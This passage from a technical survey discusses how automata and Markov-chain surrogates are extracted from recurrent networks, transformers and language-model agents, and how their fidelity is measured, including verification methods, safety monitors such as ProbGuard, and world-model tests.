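Step four of Hong and colleagues' procedure avoids relying on the surrogate by running the network on every suspected failure. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, build a whole verification method on this idea. Their method combines L* with a model checker:

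1. L* proposes an automaton.
2. The model checker looks for a forbidden string that the automaton accepts.
3. If it finds one, the researcher runs the network on it. If the network accepts the string, the search ends with a real violation. If not, L* uses the string to correct the automaton.
4. If the automaton satisfies the property, a random test looks for strings that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. Any such string goes back to L*. If there are none, the search reports that the property holds, with a statistical guarantee.

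The random test can ignore strings that only the automaton accepts, since the network can't violate the property by rejecting them. The last step's guarantee is the transfer bound, so it has the same weakness on rare inputs. But a reported violation is certain, whatever the surrogate's fidelity.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared this *property-directed verification* with testing the network directly and with extracting a complete surrogate before checking it. They trained networks on 30 random regular languages and wrote 138 specifications, each of which allowed every string in the language and usually some others. Each run had a ten-minute limit.

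| Method | Violations found (138 specifications) | Average length of violating string | Average time | Average number of queries to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct random testing | 122 | 111 | 92 s | 286,063 |
| Extraction, then model checking | 30 | 7 | 444 s | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed verification | 109 | 11 | 21 s | 28,318 |

Extracting a complete surrogate first was the worst approach, producing automata with 319 states on average, compared with 26 for the property-directed method. Many networks had probably learned something more complicated than the target language, and L* spent its time on details irrelevant to the property.

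Direct testing found the most violations but was slower than the property-directed method, partly because it required larger samples. By the published formulas, direct testing needed about 16.6 million strings to declare a property satisfied, while the first random test in the property-directed method needed 16,589. A direct test that finds no violations could support the same conclusion with about 15,200 strings. If the 16 direct tests that found no violations all ran to the time limit, they account for about 70 of the 92 seconds.

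The stronger argument for the property-directed method is that its counterexamples are easier to understand. For example, one violating string was abcee, and the automaton had a loop on abce. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the loop up to 100 times, and the network wrongly accepted every resulting string. For 81 of the 109 violations, they found a loop that produced more than 20 further violations in 100 attempts.

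A surrogate can serve this purpose even if it is a very poor copy of the network. Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained seven networks to recognise chains of contact through which a disease might spread. The specification allowed only chains in which each person had met the next at some time. The networks averaged 99% accuracy on test data, but all seven accepted chains containing a meeting that never took place. The property-directed method found a two-person example for each network, using automata with only two states and taking 0.41 seconds on average. Complete extraction also found a violation in every network, but took about 11 minutes on average.

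The number of violations found also depends on how the random test draws its strings. The property-directed method found 109 violations when Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated strings from the proposed automaton, 94 when they used ordinary random strings, and only 30 when they favoured strings near the network's decision boundary. The choice of generator also affects what can be concluded from a passed test.

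The same method can check the network's own stability, using a specification that requires the network to give every string near a chosen input the same label. Stability is then a property of single strings, so the transfer bound applies, but the neighbourhood may be far too small for the bound to be useful. A string of 50 binary symbols has about 2.4 million neighbours within five substitutions, or roughly two in every billion strings of that length. A violation rate below 1% over all strings is therefore no evidence of stability. The random test must sample from the neighbourhood itself, as Khmelnitsky and colleagues did in their direct comparison tests.

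### Learning only the violations

Mayr and colleagues apply L* to the set of violations (the strings that the network accepts and the property forbids) instead of building a surrogate for the network. To answer a membership query, they run the network on the string and check the string against the property.

If L* returns an automaton that accepts at least one string, the network certainly violates the property, because L* creates an accepting state only after a query has found a real violation. The automaton then approximately describes all the violations. If it accepts nothing and passes the random test, the violation rate is below the chosen bound with the chosen confidence. In that case the method has done no more than direct testing would, since neither L*'s queries nor the random sample contained a violation.

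The researcher only needs a way to check individual strings against the property, so an automaton need not be able to express it. Mayr and colleagues could therefore check whether a network accepted only balanced brackets. They could also treat disagreement between two networks as the violation to learn, and in one case found that the networks differed on the empty string.

Checking a surrogate can give misleading results, as it did for the cruise-controller network. Mayr and colleagues first extracted automata from the network and checked the braking rule on them. Five of the seven automata obtained within the time limit violated the rule, but the network rejected every violating string that the model checker produced. They also tried two million random strings for each of the five automata and found none on which both the automaton and the network violated the rule. The average disagreement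 bounds for these automata were 7.3% and 22.7%, easily large enough to allow violations that the network did not share.

Learning the violations directly gave no such false alarms. Every run took less than a second and ended with an automaton that accepts nothing, whereas extraction took 68 seconds on average with the loosest setting and 135 seconds with the next loosest. With the strictest setting, this empty result supports a violation rate of at most 0.01% with 99% confidence, but it does not prove that the network always follows the rule.

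Mayr and colleagues also tested whether the method finds known errors. They trained a network on sequences of actions from an online shop and deliberately included some invalid sequences, such as buying with an empty cart. The network scored 100% on its test set. The method found that the network had learned the invalid sequences, and the automaton for the empty-cart violations showed that they occurred after the customer had opened a session and listed the available products.

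Another network classified system logs as normal or anomalous. On a balanced test set of 33,600 logs, it never labelled an anomalous log as normal. Yet the method found logs that the network accepted as normal even though they contained message types absent from the normal training logs. On average, it found the first such log in less than six seconds.

When violations exist, describing them can take longer than extracting a surrogate. For the empty-cart rule, with a permitted error of 1%, the method took 175 seconds on average, compared with 36 for extraction. However, it found the first violation within four seconds, and anyone who only needs to know whether a violation exists can stop there. For a network that recognises a particular feature in DNA sequences, every attempt at extraction ran out of time, while the violation search finished and found no violations.

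### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) objects to relying on surrogates as explanations. A surrogate that matched the network perfectly would make the network unnecessary. If the two sometimes disagree, the surrogate's explanation is wrong in those cases, and a user who can't tell which cases they are can't fully trust the explanation or the network. Rudin adds that a surrogate may give the same answers as the network for different reasons, so its explanation can be wrong even where the two agree.

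One reply is that a stated error bound is enough for some uses. Chen and colleagues argue that an approximate model with a statistical guarantee can help verify a program, even though the guarantee falls short of a proof. An online shop might reasonably accept a network that mishandles at most one order in 10,000, if the test orders resemble real ones. A developer looking for faults needs even less assurance, because they can check each suspected fault by running the network.

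This reply works for error rates over many inputs, but Rudin's objection still holds in two situations. The first is when a patient or a defendant wants to know the reason for one decision. Running both models on that person's case shows whether their labels agree, but not whether the network used the surrogate's reasons. The second is when the dangerous inputs are rarer than the disagreements that the bound permits.

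Rudin's alternative is to use an interpretable model in the first place. If that model is an automaton, a property proved of it holds for the system in use without a transfer bound, because the automaton is the system. How much accuracy is lost depends on the task. Hong and colleagues trained register automata on labelled examples, and the automata were at least 99.4% accurate on all eleven number patterns, about as good as the networks. On the handwritten digits, the automaton reached 95.4%, compared with 98.6% for the LSTM and 98.5% for the transformer.

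## What do agreement scores show about finite-state models of language models?

Unlike a classifier, which gives each input one label, a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, so its finite-state surrogate must produce probabilities too. Most researchers use a *Markov chain*, which has finitely many states and a fixed probability for each move between them.

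A recurrent network stores all its information about earlier input in one hidden state, whereas a transformer computes a separate vector for every token at every layer and can use the vectors of earlier tokens. Anyone extracting an automaton from a transformer therefore has to decide which of these vectors counts as the state. For language models, there is also usually no known correct automaton to compare the extracted one with, since nobody has one for English.

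In a sense, a language model is already a finite-state machine. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) describes it as a Markov chain of order K, in which the next token depends on the last K tokens and K is the model's maximum context length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, that chain has about 10^4,699 states. Using only the last token as the state gives a manageable chain, but the paper acknowledges that real language models depend on more than the last token. A useful surrogate has to have more states than this simple chain and fewer than the full one.

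A program is hard to find inside a transformer because several features can share the same directions in a vector. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by training a new kind of transformer whose internal variables become discrete, so that they can extract a program from it. The program describes the new network, not an existing language model.

### The same most likely token

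The closest equivalent of label agreement is *top-1 agreement*, the share of contexts in which the surrogate and the network have the same most likely next token. It ignores all the other probabilities. Suppose that only three tokens are possible:

| Next token | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 98% |
| B | 35% | 1% |
| C | 25% | 1% |

Top-1 agreement is 100%, yet the network produces B or C 60% of the time and the surrogate only 2% of the time. If these probabilities applied at each of ten steps, the surrogate would produce ten As in a row 82% of the time, and the network would do so about once in 9,500 attempts.

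The score can also understate how similar the models are. If the network gives two tokens probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, and the surrogate gives them 49.9% and 50.1%, top-1 agreement for that prediction is zero even though the probabilities are almost identical.

A measure that uses all the probabilities is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. With p(x) for the network's probability of token x and q(x) for the surrogate's,

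KL = Σ_x p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x))

It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. It is 1.69 for the table and less than 0.00001 for the near-tie.

Top-1 agreement is the right score for a model that always outputs its most likely token. But it compares one token at a time, so a high score doesn't guarantee that two models will generate the same long text. One-step agreement on states has the same limitation.

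Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, used top-1 agreement to check a different kind of surrogate. They studied language models that store facts about a user between conversations. These systems *write* facts to memory, *manage* them (by adding, updating, deleting or ignoring) and *read* them to answer questions. To find out which internal features are involved in each operation, they used a *replacement model*. It keeps the transformer's attention but replaces the feed-forward block in each layer with a *transcoder*, which approximates that block with a small number of active features.

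They compared each replacement with its original on 50 prompts per operation, for four sizes of the model Qwen-3:

| Model size (parameters) | Top-1 agreement | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 98.7% | 0.0004 |
| 4 billion | 97.3% | 0.0026 |
| 8 billion | 97.3% | 0.0015 |
| 14 billion | 98.7% | 0.0012 |

Each row averages three operations, covering 150 prompts in total. The percentages correspond to two or four disagreements, so the difference between the rows means little. If the prompts were a random sample, two disagreements in 150 would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 4%.

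In the smallest model, switching off the ten most important features for managing memory clearly changed the output, but switching off the ten most important for writing or reading had no detectable effect. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models develop mechanisms for managing memories before mechanisms for extracting and using facts. A poor replacement model could have produced the same pattern, but they take the agreement score of 98.7% to rule that out.

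The score and the low KL divergence both make a gross failure of the replacement unlikely. But the score can't show that ten features are enough to reveal the computation. If the transcoders spread writing across hundreds of features, the replacement's output could match the original's even if switching off any ten of those features had almost no effect. Mao and colleagues found some spreading in the 8-billion-parameter model, where the effect for writing rose from 0.224 with ten features to 0.358 with a hundred.

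Their tracing method also adds a correction for the transcoders' errors on each input. If the agreement test included this correction, high agreement would be weak evidence that the transcoders themselves were accurate.

### A Markov chain from hidden vectors

In *LUNA*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to apply the methods for recurrent networks to large language models with accessible internals, such as Llama. They record the vectors that the transformer's layers produce as it generates text, compress them to fewer dimensions, and divide the compressed space into abstract states. They then fit a Markov chain to the moves between states, and also try a hidden Markov model, in which the states themselves are unobserved. Finally, they score the states for a quality of interest, such as truthfulness.

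Their purpose was to detect abnormal behaviour. LUNA flags a new text that takes the model through states with poor scores. Song and colleagues tested whether it could detect inputs in an unusual style, inputs altered to fool the model, and false answers, across three language models and 180 combinations of settings. For the altered inputs, the area under the ROC curve reached 83%, meaning that LUNA rated a random altered input as more suspicious than a random normal one 83% of the time. This figure measures how well LUNA detects altered inputs, not how closely the Markov chain follows the language model.

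Song and colleagues also used twelve measures of the abstract model's quality. Several of these, including coverage, sensitivity and entropy, are not agreement scores, because they do not compare the chain's predictions with the language model's outputs. Coverage measures how much of the model's behaviour falls within the known states, sensitivity measures how easily a small change to a vector moves it to another state, and entropy measures how unpredictable the chain is. A chain with a single state covers every vector, never changes state when a vector is disturbed, and is perfectly predictable, but it contains no information about the network.

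### Markov models of agents

Later work often models an *agent* (a language model that takes actions step by step) and builds the states from what the agent does, which avoids having to choose a vector inside the transformer. The chain therefore describes the agent and its surroundings together.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) defines each state by a few yes/no conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. It uses recorded runs to estimate the probability of moving from one state to another, then uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the agent will stay safe from its current state. When that chance falls below a threshold, the monitor warns or stops the agent.

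On simulated household tasks, warnings cut the share of unsafe runs from 40.6% to 14.1%, while task completion fell from 59.4% to 47.7%. Stopping the agent instead cut unsafe runs to 2.6%, but completion fell to 10.4%. In a driving simulator, where the monitored system was not a language model, the longest average warning before a collision was 38.7 seconds, but the threshold that produced it also triggered an alarm in every safe scenario. The longest warning without false alarms was 15.8 seconds.

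These figures show that the monitor is useful, but a monitor can be useful even if its model is crude. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues give a PAC analysis of the chain's accuracy. The guarantee they use there requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs per household task, and they collected 30. They also point out that the guarantee would cover only errors in estimating the probabilities. If the yes/no conditions leave out something that affects the agent's next move, more runs won't correct the resulting error.

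*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) groups an agent's steps into states and fits a Markov chain to predict the probability of success within any given number of steps. For seven simulated agent designs, the authors fitted a chain to 200 runs and tested its predictions on another 200. The predicted probability was never more than 5.3 percentage points off. But they had generated all the runs from Markov chains, and they accept that the result doesn't show that real agents behave like Markov chains.

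A more informative control in the same paper used 15 sets of generated runs in which the next state depended on the last two states. The chains fitted to these runs used only the last state. Comparing the times at which runs succeeded did not reveal this error in any of the 15 chains, but a statistical test for dependence on earlier states revealed it in all of them. A surrogate can therefore predict when an agent finishes and still have the wrong transitions.

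In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) judge their chains by what people and other models can do with them. To build the chains, they use a language model to sort an agent's actions and their results into categories, and a learning algorithm to merge histories that seem to have similar futures. They used 20 runs per task from a security-testing agent. A smaller model succeeded in 17 of 60 attempts with guidance drawn from the chains, and in 3 of 60 without it. Three other ways of giving the guidance produced 1, 5 and 5 successes.

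The gain suggests that the chains contain useful information, but it doesn't show that their probabilities are accurate. If an agent makes a certain move in 6 of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for that move's probability is 12% to 54%.

Researchers also fit Markov chains to the reasoning that language models write out before answering. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) clusters the reasoning steps and estimates the probabilities of moving between clusters. *PRISM* (2026) has a language model sort the steps into four categories, such as "analysis and computation", and lets the next category depend on several earlier ones. The states in both papers describe the written reasoning, which may differ from the computation that produced it.

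An agent normally rereads its whole history before each action. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) replace that history with a compact state, which a short program updates after every step. They deliberately measure whether the agent still succeeds rather than whether it takes the same actions as it would with the full history, because many tasks have several good solutions.

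They also prove how the two criteria are related. Let J be the probability of success with the full history and J′ the probability with the compact state. At each step, take the *total variation distance* between the two agents' action probabilities, which is the most by which they can differ on any set of actions. If B is the expected sum of these distances over a run, then

J − J′ ≤ |J − J′| ≤ B

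Close agreement on actions guarantees similar success rates, but two models can also succeed equally often while choosing different actions. The guarantee weakens as runs get longer. Over 20 steps, an average distance of 0.01 per step allows success rates to differ by up to 20 percentage points.

The compact states reduced the agent's average input by up to 71% in one text-based simulated environment and 57% in the other. The success rate was 1.7 points higher than with the full history (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3). Like Zhou's extraction "using" a network, this is a sensible way to get a good system, but a high success rate is not evidence that the compact state reproduces the original agent's behaviour.

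### Legal moves without a coherent map

When the correct automaton is known, researchers can test whether a language model has learned its states. A common test checks whether the automaton allows the model's most likely next token. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a model can pass this test almost perfectly without tracking the state at all.

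"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" gives the example of a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. Suppose each column holds 1,000 discs, and a model always gives all seven columns the same probability, whatever is on the board. A column can take another disc unless it is full, so every move the model predicts is legal in about 99.3% of the possible positions.

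The test fails because it looks only one move ahead. Suppose two boards are empty except for the first column, which holds three discs on one board and five on the other. Both allow the same moves for a long time. Telling them apart takes 996 more discs in that column, which fit on the first board but not on the second. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that any two different states of a minimal automaton have a continuation that distinguishes them, but it may be long.

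Vafa and colleagues therefore test two abilities:

- *Compression.* Take two histories that lead to the same true state. The model should allow the same continuations after both.
- *Distinction.* Take two histories that lead to different states. The model should allow the continuations that are legal after only one of them, and only after that one.

The distinction test uses the shortest continuations that separate the two states. *Recall* is the share of these continuations that also separate the histories according to the model, and *precision* is the share of the model's separating continuations that are correct. In the compression test, precision is 1 if the model allows the same continuations after both histories. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above a threshold, which was 1% in the main experiment.

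"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" describes transformers trained on driving directions between Manhattan intersections, based on taxi trips. One training set contained shortest routes, another contained shortest routes under randomly altered street lengths, and the third contained random walks. The true state consists of the current intersection and the destination.

| Training data | Next turn is legal | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
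|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 3% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest routes | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest routes | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The legal-turn scores are rounded, and no model scored perfectly. A simple classifier could also identify the current intersection from the trained models' vectors at least 91% of the time. But even the best model treated two routes to the same state differently about half the time.

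Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's directions. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers. As a control, they added errors to correct directions at the model's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, which suggests that the model's errors were not just occasional slips.

The faults had practical effects. The model trained on shortest routes produced valid directions 99% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, the rate fell to 66%, and at 10% it fell to 6%. The random-walk model handled these detours far better.

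The training data may partly explain the low distinction score. A perfect predictor of shortest routes should give a low probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, and the test counts this as a failure to allow the turn. This doesn't explain the poor compression, because the shortest way onward depends only on the current intersection and the destination. The threshold may partly explain the poor compression. If a turn has a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after another, the model fails the test even though the probabilities barely differ. Vafa and colleagues tried other thresholds and acceptance rules to check how much their results depended on these choices.

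The same problem appeared outside maps. Two transformers trained on the board game Othello did about equally well on the older tests, but only the one trained on synthetic games did well on compression and distinction. On small seating puzzles, GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but had a compression precision of 0.21. Correct behaviour on well-formed inputs also hid errors in the later bracket-trained transformer, which accepted many ill-formed strings although a learner had extracted the exact grammar from it.

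All these tests compare a network with the true automaton, so they don't measure a surrogate's fidelity. But they could if a researcher replaced the true automaton with an extracted one. If two histories lead to the same state of the surrogate, the network should treat their continuations alike. This would test the surrogate's states more directly than top-1 agreement does.

### Recovering a known random process

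Vafa and colleagues name the restriction to deterministic automata as their main limitation. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) ran a related test on random processes, also with a known ground truth. Each process has four hidden states, and an observer sees only the symbols it emits. At every step, the process emits one of six symbols, with probabilities that depend on its current state, then stays in that state or moves to another with fixed probabilities.

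X kept the moves the same and varied how much the symbols reveal. The first state emits its most common symbol 78% of the time in the easy setting, 45% in the medium setting and 24% in the hard setting. X trained five small two-layer transformers per setting to predict the next symbol, and all 15 came very close to the best possible predictions.

The extraction worked as follows:

1. Record the network's vectors at one layer and group them into four clusters with k-means.
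2. Use the true states on these sequences to decide which cluster corresponds to which state.
3. Fix the clusters, run the network on new sequences, and count its moves between clusters.
4. Compare the resulting probabilities with the true ones, using the KL divergence averaged over the four states.

X then repeated the procedure on untrained networks with the same design. Another control shuffled the sequence of recovered states, which preserved each state's frequency but destroyed the order.

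| Setting | Error, trained network | Error, untrained network | Error, shuffled states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

A chain that contains no information, giving every move a probability of 25%, would have an error of about 0.367, calculated from the published process. The extracted chain was therefore hardly better than this in the hard setting. X found the same decline from easy to hard with a second set of moves.

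In the easy setting, a network with random weights did almost as well as the trained one, and the difference was within the variation between runs. Without that comparison, this setting would look like the clearest success, because the trained network's error is less than a third of the shuffled control's. Random weights still turn different recent symbols into different vectors, and when symbols reveal the state clearly, clustering those vectors can recover much of the process. The shuffled control shows only that the order of the states carries information, not that the network learned that information.

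Only the medium setting gives evidence of learning. Training reduced the error in all five runs, by 0.049 on average. X added the untrained control for these transitions in a revision of the paper, and the control considerably weakened the conclusion about the easy setting.

The same control undermined another high score. A linear model could use the trained networks' vectors to reconstruct the probabilities that an ideal observer would give to the four hidden states, explaining 92.5% of their variation in the easy setting. It did about equally well with untrained networks' vectors, and as well or better with just the last four symbols.

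The errors in the table measure how far the extracted chain is from the true process, not its fidelity to the network. The chain comes from the network's moves between clusters, so it could describe those moves exactly and still differ greatly from the true process. The networks in the hard setting predicted symbols almost perfectly, so a high error there doesn't mean they failed to learn. Even an ideal observer could name the current hidden state only 38% of the time in that setting. A good predictor should track how likely each state is, and those likelihoods need not form four separate clusters.

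Another of X's tests, which is closer to next-state agreement, measures how much knowing the current cluster helps predict the next one on new sequences. The gain was 0.104 nats (the unit of the KL divergence used here) in the easy setting, 0.032 in the medium one and almost zero in the hard one. The published process implies a gain of about 0.32 for the true hidden states, so the clusters' gain was about a third of that in the easy setting and a tenth in the medium one.

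X also intervened on the networks to test whether the clusters matter for their outputs. One test replaced a network's vector with one from another sequence. If a cluster is a real state, a vector from the same cluster should change the output little, and one from a different cluster should change it more. The other test, *state forcing*, replaced the vector with the average of a chosen cluster and compared the output with the true symbol probabilities for the corresponding state. The table gives KL divergences.

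| Setting | Output change, same cluster | Output change, different cluster | Distance from target, no forcing | Distance, correct cluster | Distance, wrong cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.009 | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Medium | 0.007 | 0.080 | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Hard | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.022 | 0.023 |

In the easy and medium settings, the choice of cluster clearly mattered. In the hard setting, forcing the wrong cluster brought the output as close to the target as forcing the correct one, so the improvement did not depend on the state.

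Because these tests compare the clusters with the network's actual outputs, they are better evidence about the network than the transition error is. But they change only one vector at one layer. If the layer's label follows the usual numbering from zero, this is the last layer, where the vector alone determines the next-symbol probabilities and can't affect later steps. The tests would then show that vectors in a cluster produce similar outputs, but not that the clusters drive the network's later transitions.

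X draws no conclusion about full-size language models. According to X, a comparable test on ordinary text would need a candidate state defined independently of the clustering, fresh test examples, and controls for what the visible context and the untrained architecture already provide.
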